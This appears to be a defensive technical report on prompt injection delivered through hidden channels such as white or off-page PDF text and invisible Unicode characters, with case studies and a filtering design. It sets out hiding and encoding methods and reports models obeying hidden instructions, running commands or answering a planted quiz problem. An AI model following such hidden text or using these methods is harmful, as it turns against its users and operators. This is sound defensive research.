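# Monitoring hidden input channels and filtering output to defend language model applications against prompt injection

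## How language model applications take in text, and how prompt injection works

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text that plausibly follows it. A language model application is software built around such a model, for example a chatbot that searches the web or an assistant that sorts email. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. That text often arrives in material the application collects itself, such as a web page or a PDF, and it can be placed where a person viewing the material would not notice it. A hidden channel is any part of an input that reaches the model without appearing to the person relying on it. Defenders can inspect what goes into the model (input monitoring) and check what comes out (output filtering). How well either works depends on how these applications handle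 text.

### From a question to an answer

When an office worker asks an assistant to check the refund terms on a supplier's website, the application places the worker's question after a system prompt. The assistant's developer writes this prompt as a set of standing instructions that describe the assistant's job, the rules it should follow and the tools it may use.

Next the application fetches the supplier's page. The page arrives as HTML, the code from which a browser draws it, and the application normally converts this to plain text before passing it on. This step is called extraction, and PDFs, emails and office files each have their own form of it. A simple extraction program keeps all the text it finds in the code, including text a browser wouldn't display. The page on the worker's screen, the text the model receives and the text a security check inspects can therefore all differ.

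The application then joins the pieces into one long text, and a program called a tokeniser cuts that text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. For example, "refund" might be one token and "nonrefundable" three. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only the sequence of numbers. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

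Some applications only display the answer. In others, the model can also output a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a search of the worker's mailbox for messages from the supplier. The application recognises the format, runs the function and appends the result to the same sequence, and the model continues from there. An agent is an application that works through a task in many such steps. It may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and each round can bring in more text from outside.

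### Why nothing separates instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

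In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model processes all text the same way; in the post's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The supplier's refund terms and the developer's standing instructions therefore go through the same calculation, and both affect the output. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and that they should work on reducing its likelihood and impact.

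Developers use special tokens, called role tags, to mark where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own earlier output and tool results begin and end. Training then teaches the model to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But this is a learned tendency, and no part of the program enforces it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far the tendency holds. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn to recognise only the tag. They then tested the classifiers on text whose style and tag disagreed. Passages that sounded like a user's message were classified as one even when their tag marked them as a tool result. The degree of confusion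 also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

Training has still helped against ordinary injections. In another of their tests, an agent had to summarise a web page containing one, and OpenAI models from 2025 followed it in 0–2% of trials, except for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which followed it in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute such results mostly to memorised attack patterns. They cite earlier work in which human testers, and attacks adapted to the defence, succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low rate on a fixed set of test injections is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

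### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in outside content, and the user is usually the victim.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model. But once an application retrieves text, anyone who can write to a source it is likely to retrieve can reach the model without access to the application. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running code from a stranger. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's Edge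 browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

An attacker can publish a page and wait for an application to fetch it, or send an email to someone whose assistant processes the inbox. Microsoft adds shared documents and the data that tools return, and notes that an injection needs no special file format and can be carried in a plain text file. An injection works because its words are in the token stream, so the attacker doesn't have to hide them, though hiding them keeps people from noticing. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The same sentence in ordinary black type might influence the model just as much, but a recruiter who opened the file would see it.

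### Retrieval, embeddings and vector databases

Many applications also draw on a stored collection, such as a company's manuals or a customer's past emails. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored documents relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt. To find them, the application usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A model trained to give similar texts similar lists produces them. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question "How do I reset my password?" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), a stored note on recovering a lost login has (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and the canteen menu has (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the products,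 and dividing by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the question and the login note this gives 0.76 / (0.93 × 0.83), or about 0.99. For the question and the menu it gives about 0.27. A vector database stores embeddings and returns the entries closest to the question, in this case the login note. The application then adds the note's text to the prompt.

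The comparison ranks texts by closeness of meaning and ignores who wrote them. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can therefore get text into later prompts, if someone asks a question close enough to its subject. The stored embeddings are also sensitive, because embedding inversion can reconstruct much of the original text from them.

### What an injection can achieve

The mildest result is a false answer. Greshake and colleagues described injections that make a model summarise a document wrongly, hide particular sources or add undisclosed advertising. They also found that the model might search further for evidence to support the planted claim. A reader who asked for a summary to avoid reading the original would struggle to notice any of this.

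If the application has tools, an injection can make it take unwanted actions. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who tricks an assistant with email access into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. An assistant that can run commands may run the attacker's commands with the user's permissions.

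The third result is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. An injection can instruct the model to search the user's conversations or documents and send out what it finds, for instance in the URL of a link or image.

The damage from an injection depends far more on what the application is allowed to do than on how clever the planted text is. David C suggests that designers assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If a chatbot can only display plain text to one user, an injection can do little beyond making its answers less accurate. Because all text in a prompt is meant to influence the output, Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. An injection can also return in later sessions if the application saves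 it to long-term memory or a document collection.

### The OWASP categories

Security teams often refer to these risks by their codes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a ranked list of ten risks for language model applications. Two entries in the 2025 edition are relevant to hidden input. LLM01:2025 is prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers the storage side of RAG: unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks between groups that share one database, embedding inversion, poisoned documents, and unintended changes in how the model behaves once retrieval is added. In one of its scenarios, the recruiter's system stores the CV with hidden text, and the planted instruction takes effect only when somebody later asks about the candidate.

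A newer edition replaced that list in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says it has new rankings and data from thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stays first, as LLM01:2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses drop to ninth and become LLM09:2026, with their scope unchanged according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new list by the security vendor Invicti. Their old number, LLM08, now refers to "hidden context exposure", which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains as the disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions and similar material that developers keep from users. This category covers leaks of the operator's own text, not hidden text that an outsider has planted.

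Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten because practitioners voted for it. Invicti reports that their vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and an analysis of incidents for one quarter. The analysis started from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, since it would also be low if attacks were rare or went unnoticed. Microsoft's records give OWASP's view some support, as the company lists indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI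 vulnerabilities reported to it.

### How to measure a detector

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises designers to expect that some attacks will succeed and to combine several defences. A detector that scans incoming text is one such defence, and three figures describe how well it does. Suppose 1,000 documents reach an application, 20 of them contain an injection, and the detector produces these results:

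| | Contains an injection | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Let through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of injections that the detector catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain an injection, 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

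Precision depends on how common injections are, but recall and the false-positive rate do not, so long as the documents stay similar in kind. If the same detector scans 100,000 documents that include only 10 injections, it will catch about 8 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 0.16%. Anyone reviewing the alerts by hand would open more than 600 documents for each real injection, and an application that blocked every flagged document would block one in twenty harmless documents. A published recall figure is hard to use without the false-positive rate and some estimate of how often injections occur.

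The compliance rate is the share of trials in which the model follows the injected instruction. Ye and colleagues recorded compliance rates of 0–2% for ordinary injections. Multiplying the compliance rate by the detector's miss rate gives an estimate of how many injections take effect. For example, a 20% miss rate and a 2% compliance rate give 0.4%. This estimate is too low if the model is more likely to follow the injections that get past the detector than the rest, and an attacker who can test against both the detector and the model will look for such injections.

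## What makes an input channel hidden

A person, the model and a security check can each get a different version of the same input. The human view is what the person sees, the model view is what the model receives, and the scanner view is what the security check inspects. An instruction is hidden if it is in the model view but not the human view. A hidden instruction escapes the check if it is also missing from the scanner view.

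| In the human view? | In the model view? | In the scanner view? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Visible, and the check can catch it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Visible, but the check misses it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hidden, but the check can catch it |
| No | Yes | No | Hidden, and it escapes the check |
| No | No | Yes | No danger to this model, but a possible false alarm |

Character counts give a rough measure of how much of a model's input is hidden from the reader. The security vendor ReversingLabs describes a test in which researchers at Forcepoint, another vendor, sent an email with invisible text to a summarising service. The model received 1,009 characters, but the reader saw only 537. The other 472, or 47%, contained instructions to summarise the hidden text instead of the real message and to mention neither that message nor the instructions.

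A security scanner and a model can see different text in the same file, too. Many programs extract text from PDFs with pdftotext, which ignores anything placed outside the page boundary. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that ChatGPT still read such text. A security check built on pdftotext would therefore miss an instruction placed there.

Sometimes the scanner is itself a language model, and the attacker wants it to read the hidden text. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice. Its hidden text told any language model reading it to classify the message as benign, which could only work if the scanner read that text. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections their company, Sublime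 Security, was seeing in the wild targeted AI security tools.

### The invoice emails of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security saw a campaign with a different target, assistants that read and act on an employee's mail. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, under 26 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails in detail.

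The person who opened one of these messages, typically a financial controller, saw ordinary invoice fraud. A North American cybersecurity company appeared to be asking for about $88,000. The message used the name of a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, included a fabricated thread of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

The email's code also contained an element that mail programs would not show. Its text was white and tiny, in a box with no height or width, and it was marked so that screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, would skip it. Inside the element, the attacker had written an instruction in Unicode tag characters, which correspond one to one to ordinary letters but which mail programs do not display. Either the styling or the characters alone would normally have kept the instruction off the screen. The characters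 also hid it from any filter that searched the code for suspicious English words.

The assistant determined what the model received. If the extraction program kept both the element and the characters, the model view contained everything the controller saw plus the instruction to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the target company. The attacker had made the address look like one for confirming payments. Staff who handle invoices might then have received this invoice from a colleague's account.

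Sublime tested several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. The models that never mentioned it may have read the instruction and ignored it, or the assistant may have removed the characters before they reached the model view. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email, so the campaign shows what attackers are trying but not how often it works.

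The scanner view also varied. A check that read only the displayed text would have found a suspicious invoice but no injection. A word filter running on the raw code would have received the instruction in a form it could not read, so a view has to mean the text a reader or program can make out, regardless of the bytes in the file. Sublime's detector found the instruction by examining the HTML and the individual characters. It also detected ordinary signs of fraud, such as a request for money from a first-time sender, which could have stopped the email even if the detector had missed the injection.

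### Cases that test the definition

Web authors write image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. Sighted users don't normally see these descriptions, but an extraction program may pass them to the model. The same description can therefore be in one employee's human view and hidden from a colleague. The definition allows for this because it depends on the person relying on the input. The setting in the October emails that silenced screen readers makes sense because a blind controller might otherwise have heard something odd.

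Tiny text is harder to classify because there is no natural cut-off between small print and text too small to read. A footnote in six-point type is in the human view because anyone who looks can read it, even if few people bother. Text one pixel high is outside the human view, and Murray notes that very small text can look like a short straight line. A workable rule is that text is visible if a person with ordinary eyesight could read it at the size at which the document normally opens. By this rule, an instruction on page 60 of a contract that nobody finishes is visible, though it might fool the model and escape the reader's notice as well as a hidden one would.

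HTML comments are notes that developers leave in a page's code and browsers don't display. If the extraction program drops them too, an instruction in a comment never reaches the model, so it isn't hidden in the defined sense. But *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites work on agents whose models received raw text with the comments still in it. The same page can therefore be harmless to one application and dangerous to another, so inspecting a file alone can't show whether it contains a hidden channel. An update to the extraction program could also expose an application that was previously safe.

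*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a more awkward case, involving two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same when printed. Both showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version had extra material in its text layer, the machine-readable text that lets people search and copy a PDF's contents. The additions included a request that an AI solver identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a phrase from *The Shining*, and a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

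Both assistants solved the problems on the page in the first version. In the second, they also solved the sixth problem but did not visibly comply with the other hidden requests. Claude noted that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but then solved the problem. Howard ran each version once per assistant and could not see how either one processed the PDF, so the four answer sheets are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

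The sixth problem was clearly in the model view and missing from the human view. Whether it was an injection is less clear, because the user had asked for the whole quiz and the file did contain six problems. Howard argues that permission to answer a quiz does not cover every string a program can extract from it. That seems right, since the user saw only five problems and could not have intended a sixth. The result was harmless, and both assistants disclosed it, so the user could find out. But the models, which had rejected the requests that looked like an attack, accepted the one that looked like part of the task. An attacker might try to exploit the same behavior by planting an extra line in a list of invoices to pay.

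### Hidden and malicious are different properties

Some people hide instructions to catch others breaking rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did so in 2026, after its reviewers had agreed to a policy on the use of language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers. If a reviewer gave a paper to a model, the instructions would subtly influence the resulting review, leaving traces the organisers could look for. They removed the reviews that broke the policy. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the conference also rejected just under 500 papers over violations, about 2% of all submissions.

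These instructions meet the definition of prompt injection because they made a reviewer's model do something the reviewer did not intend. In the three views they look exactly like an author's hidden request for a favourable review, but ICML treats the two very differently. In its 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), ICML called the request for praise an attempt to subvert peer review, even when the reviewer is breaking the rules by using a model, and compared it to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take one. ICML accepted hidden prompts that only detect AI use. For the 2026 conference, ICML (2026) banned prompt injection by authors, then added in February that it would not penalise prompts that merely try to detect AI reviewing.

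The Transmitter quotes a researcher named Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some problem submissions but does not fix the larger faults of peer review. Shah, who led ICML's effort, defends them as "viable and feasible" and says they identified hundreds of reviewers. ICML says the measure is not difficult to circumvent, so the number of reviewers caught is better read as a minimum.

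Similar techniques have spread beyond peer review. Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a system that adds hidden marks to exam PDFs without changing the visible page, because students were uploading exams to a model. Murray found hidden instructions with many other purposes in real documents. Almost all of those in CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate. A book chapter contained one for chatbots to tell readers where the information had come from, and a web page contained one for the model to delete all data.

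An injection can also be malicious without being hidden. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on an email that misled a summariser with a visible, made-up conversation. A defender who finds hidden text therefore still has to judge what its author is asking for and whether they had the right to ask.

### Why hidden injections are hard to detect

The case for pessimism has four premises:

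1. People reviewing a document cannot see a hidden instruction.
2. There are many ways to hide text, so a list of known methods will always be incomplete.
3. Extraction discards the evidence that text was hidden.
4. Text alone does not show whether a person could see it.

If all four hold, neither a human reviewer nor a program that reads extracted text can reliably pick out hidden instructions.

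The claim about human review is true almost by definition, but only for the ordinary display. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, says invisible characters can evade both visual inspection and basic automated analysis of a file. But some text editors highlight these characters by default, and selecting everything on a page often reveals white lettering, so a suspicious reviewer can find a good deal of hidden text. Few people will check every email this way, though, and many use an assistant so that they can read less.

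Murray lists nine techniques for hiding text in web pages and PDFs alone, including matching the text to its background, covering it with an image, and using a font that displays characters as something else. The list does not include the invisible characters used in the October emails. Murray concludes that a detector should not depend on how the text was hidden, since attackers will keep looking for new ways to hide it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian, who built a detector for hidden text in PDFs, caution that their results do not show that it works reliably on families of attack it was not trained on.

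A PDF records where each piece of text is on the page, what font it uses and whether the viewer should display it. Extracting the file as plain text can remove all of this. A sentence then comes out as the same string whether it was white text beyond the margin or black text in the middle of the page, and a check that runs afterwards cannot tell which it was.

A detector that receives only a document's text cannot tell whether an instruction in it was hidden from human readers. Suppose two PDFs yield identical text, but one prints an instruction in black and the other conceals it. The detector gets the same input for both, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. If it flags both, it raises a false alarm on the open document, and if it passes both, it misses the concealed instruction. Better training cannot help, because the input doesn't include how the text was displayed. Murray's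 paper prints many injections as examples, and a text-only detector would probably flag it.

A text-only check cannot detect whether text was hidden, but it can still recognise the wording of a typical injection, and visible injections are dangerous too. Being unable to detect hiding matters mostly for false alarms. A training manual on prompt injection and an attack can contain the same sentence, and whether the author concealed it is one of the best clues for telling them apart.

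### Treating the mismatch as a signal

Murray replies to the argument that the check should run before extraction and compare the views directly. Software can render the page as a person would see it, read that image with OCR, and look for words that are in the file but not in the image. This needs no list of hiding methods, because every successful method produces the same mismatch. GitHub (2025) applies a simpler version of the idea. It warns users when a file contains hidden Unicode text, which can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI".

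A mismatch between what a person sees and what the model reads is evidence of hidden text, but hidden text is often innocent. Many ordinary web pages have such a mismatch because they include image descriptions. Microsoft (2026) found that a simple search for tag characters in email matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use those characters legitimately. The company was looking for hidden prompts, but its refined search turned up finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters, which was malicious but not prompt injection.

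Murray reduces false alarms by comparing views only for passages that already resemble an injection, so the detector again depends on wording. Its default list contains phrases such as requests to ignore previous instructions or recommend a paper. Howard's sixth problem resembles none of them, so the detector would probably miss it. Flagging every mismatch between views would catch the problem but would also flag many harmless image descriptions.

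The comparison also has to use the text that the assistant reads. If the checking program extracts text with pdftotext and the assistant reads the PDF some other way, text outside the page boundary will be missing from both sides of the comparison, and the program will find no difference even if the assistant reads that text. Murray's tool therefore enlarges the page boundaries before extracting the text. A company that buys its assistant from one supplier and its scanner from another may not know how either one reads a file.

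## Unicode characters that do not display

Computers store text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters, such as U+0041 for the capital letter A. A font supplies the shapes of visible characters, but some code points have no shape because they control how the surrounding text breaks, joins or changes direction. The October 2026 invoice emails used one family of these, the tag characters, and attackers can use at least three others. All four families have legitimate uses, so a filter cannot simply delete every invisible character.

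### The four families

The tag block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F and includes an invisible counterpart for every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard, tag characters originally labeled the language of a passage. The consortium withdrew that scheme as too complicated, then brought the characters back for flag emojis. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by the tag letters g, b, s, c and t and a closing character called cancel tag. Software that doesn't support the sequence shows a plain black flag.

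Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a harmless example of hidden text in a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A program that lists code points shows twelve tag characters between the brackets, which spell the blog's name. Whether such text stays hidden depends partly on the program that opens the file, and several readers saw garbled letters because their software had guessed the encoding wrongly.

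Zero-width characters mark boundaries or connections without taking up space. The zero-width space, U+200B, shows where a line may break in languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, separates two letters that would otherwise connect, as Persian spelling often requires. The zero-width joiner, U+200D, marks a connection between characters and also combines emojis, such as a woman and a laptop into a woman at a computer. In Indic scripts, the joiner and non-joiner select between forms of a consonant.

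A variation selector sets which version of the preceding character is displayed, such as a plain check mark or a coloured one. There are 256 of them, in the ranges U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of the combinations that have an effect. After any other character, such as an English letter, a selector changes nothing on the screen.

Bidirectional controls set the direction of text when a passage mixes a right-to-left script, such as Arabic or Hebrew, with a left-to-right one. The words remain visible, but they can appear in a different order from the one stored in the file, which is the order the model receives.

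Other code points can also be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 that Unicode classes as control or format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found that 130 had no visible effect, though some might show up in other programs. It did not test variation selectors. Unicode classes these as combining marks, along with many accents, so a filter that removes all format characters would leave them in place.

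### Why the model still receives them

A tokeniser processes code points, or the bytes that store them, so it can read a character that does not display. It must also accept characters too rare to have their own tokens, which it usually does by splitting them into bytes. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens for all 256 variation selectors. The tokenisers of GPT-4, Llama 2 and a small Mistral model turned more than 90% of the selectors into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's turned 91% into three each.

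This splitting may also explain how models can read hidden letters. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, a tag character takes four bytes, and only the fourth differs from letter to letter. A hidden sentence is therefore a simple substitution cipher, with one symbol for each letter. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a January 2024 post on Johann Rehberger's security blog, suggests that training data contained such characters, which would have given models a chance to learn the pattern.

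Zero-width characters can also disguise visible words. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) inserted them between the words of a database command and found that they became separate tokens and shifted the boundaries of the other tokens. As a result, a check for the command's usual token numbers no longer matched, though a person would still have recognised the words.

### From a demonstration to a catalogue entry

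Riley Goodside gave the first public demonstration with tag characters on 11 January 2024. Pasted text contained an invisible instruction to create an image, and ChatGPT created one. Three days later, Rehberger posted a tool that can write and reveal such text, and advised developers to filter tag characters from both prompts and responses. In an early analysis, Cisco found little evidence of use beyond researchers' experiments. Rehberger then showed that hidden tags could help extract personal data from Microsoft's Copilot, a flaw Microsoft had fixed by late August 2024.

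Banning tag characters would not stop attackers from hiding text, because other invisible characters can also encode it. Paul Butler described how the 256 variation selectors can represent any byte of data, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* later showed in 2025 that any two invisible characters are enough, one for 0 and one for 1. Many models follow text written in tag characters directly, but they usually need decoding instructions or a tool that runs code to follow text encoded in these other ways.

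In September 2025, the security company FireTail tested attacks using tag characters, which worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google said this was not a security bug because the attack "can only result in social engineering". That reasoning is weak for an assistant with tools, since a hidden instruction can trigger an action without persuading anyone. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up that hid text in variation selectors attached to an emoji. FireTail started with Gemini because tag characters had worked there in its earlier tests.

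By then attackers could also hide text in agent skills. A skill is a file of instructions that teaches an agent a task, and people download skills from public collections. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added invisible instructions to a security skill that OpenAI publishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed them and ran a command in a setup that approved commands automatically. When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, but Anthropic's chat site had no such protection for skills.

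On 22 April 2026 MITRE created a separate entry, T1027.018, for invisible Unicode. The entry mentions hidden prompt injection, but its only example is GlassWorm, malware that used private-use characters to conceal code from programmers. Unicode leaves these code points for anyone to define, and they often appear blank. To detect the technique, MITRE advises looking for scripts that contain many invisible characters and later decode and run them. This advice suits malware, but in a prompt injection the model does the decoding, so there may be no script to find. MITRE also says that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, but developers of language model applications are better placed to prevent it because they decide which characters enter the prompt.

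### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave models instructions that people can't see, reversing the usual CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle that people can solve but programs can't. Each test used one of 30 trivia questions, with a hidden instruction to reply with a specific wrong answer. A trial counted as compliance only if the reply contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

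Graves hid the instructions as tag characters, one per letter, or as zero-width characters, eight per letter. The system prompt either gave no hint, noted that certain code points held a hidden instruction, or gave full rules for decoding them. A fourth condition combined the full rules with hidden text telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Each run had 270 cases, including an unaltered version of each question as a control. Graves ran each condition at least three times, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs from five models.

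| Model | Compliance without code tool | Compliance with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program that decodes the characters exactly, instead of having to recognise them unaided. Graves also ranks the models in a list labelled tools-on, with Sonnet 4 at 47.4%. But the numbers in that list match averages over the results with and without tools, so the table is more reliable.

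These rates average over all the hint levels. Without hints or the tool, no model complied in more than 1.1% of trials. With the tool but no hints, the range was 0 to 11%. The highest rates, 98 to 100%, required both the tool and hints. Someone who plants text in a web page normally can't write to the system prompt, so the unhinted rates are the closest to ordinary indirect injection. The hinted rates are relevant where an attacker controls text such as a tool's description. Even a compliance rate of a few per cent would be serious for an agent that reads thousands of documents, though Graves's hidden instructions were only wrong quiz answers, and models might resist harmful ones more.

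The two providers' models had different weaknesses. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of zero-width instructions but almost none written in tag characters. Opus 4 followed every tag instruction and 48–68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that differences in tokenisers and training data explain this. For GPT-5.2, it seems at least as likely that OpenAI may have removed tag characters before they reached the model. With decoding rules and Python available, the model should otherwise have handled tags about as well as zero-width characters. Rehberger reported in 2025 that a few vendors already made such fixes in their APIs.

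When models were told to ignore previous instructions, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4. Every trial with that wording also included full decoding rules, while the comparison group appears to include trials with no hints. This difference could explain Sonnet 4's rise, and it makes the two falls more convincing.

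### Tests on later models

In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) tested newer models with a tool for teachers. The tool uses invisible tag characters to hide an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the instruction tells it to include a telltale line in its answer. On 5 August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each added the line in six out of six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react, probably because ChatGPT removes the characters first. In a new kind of response, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text, told the user about it and did not act on it.

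Aiersilan and colleagues also rate the Claude 3 to Claude 4 models as complying every time without hints, which seems inconsistent with Graves's near-zero rates for unhinted trials without tools. This may be partly because Aiersilan's ratings combine twelve trials per model with outside reports. Graves's hidden text also competed with the user's question, while the closing line in Aiersilan's test could be added to an otherwise complete answer. As with the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz, a model may accept a hidden request more readily when it can do the visible task too. The assignment in Aiersilan's test was also in the user's own message, which models have learned to obey more than a retrieved document.

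Several older models, including Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and some Mistral models, never added the line. Aiersilan and colleagues think their tokenisers lose the tag characters. This is doubtful, at least for Llama, because counts by Gao and colleagues show that Llama 3.1's tokeniser preserves variation selectors, which are in a neighbouring range. These models may receive the tag characters but not have learned to read them.

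The same study tested simple protections that a student could type. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text reduced compliance from six of six trials to at most one. Asking for an answer with no reminders or extra lines had almost no effect on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model first restated the assignment and a new session answered the restatement, the telltale line appeared in none of 18 trials, because the restatement contained no tag characters. None of the hidden instructions were written to overcome these protections, as a real attacker's might be.

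### Choosing what to keep

Since vendors differ and can change their products without notice, developers need their own filter. A sound design keeps invisible characters where they have a documented use and removes or flags the rest. Graves instead recommends targeting the patterns that known encoding schemes use, to avoid damaging ordinary text. This is less sound because any two different invisible characters can encode a message, so an attacker could easily switch to a new scheme.

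| Characters | Keep | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | The exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Remove and flag |
| Variation selectors | One selector, after a character Unicode lists with it | Remove, and flag runs |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | In listed emojis and where the script's spelling uses them | Remove, and flag runs |
| Zero-width space | Single ones in Thai, Khmer and similar scripts | Remove, and flag runs |
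| Bidirectional controls | In text that includes a right-to-left script | Remove both halves of a pair, and flag |
| Private-use and other invisible characters | Where the application has a known need for them | Replace with a visible marker and flag |

The flag rule has to be strict because a filter that accepted any sequence with the right format would let through up to 30 hidden characters after each black flag. The Unicode Consortium permits flag sequences of up to 32 code points for many regions, but recommends only the three in the table for general use.

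A valid variation sequence has exactly two characters, and the first can't be a variation selector, so a selector that directly follows another selector has no legitimate function.

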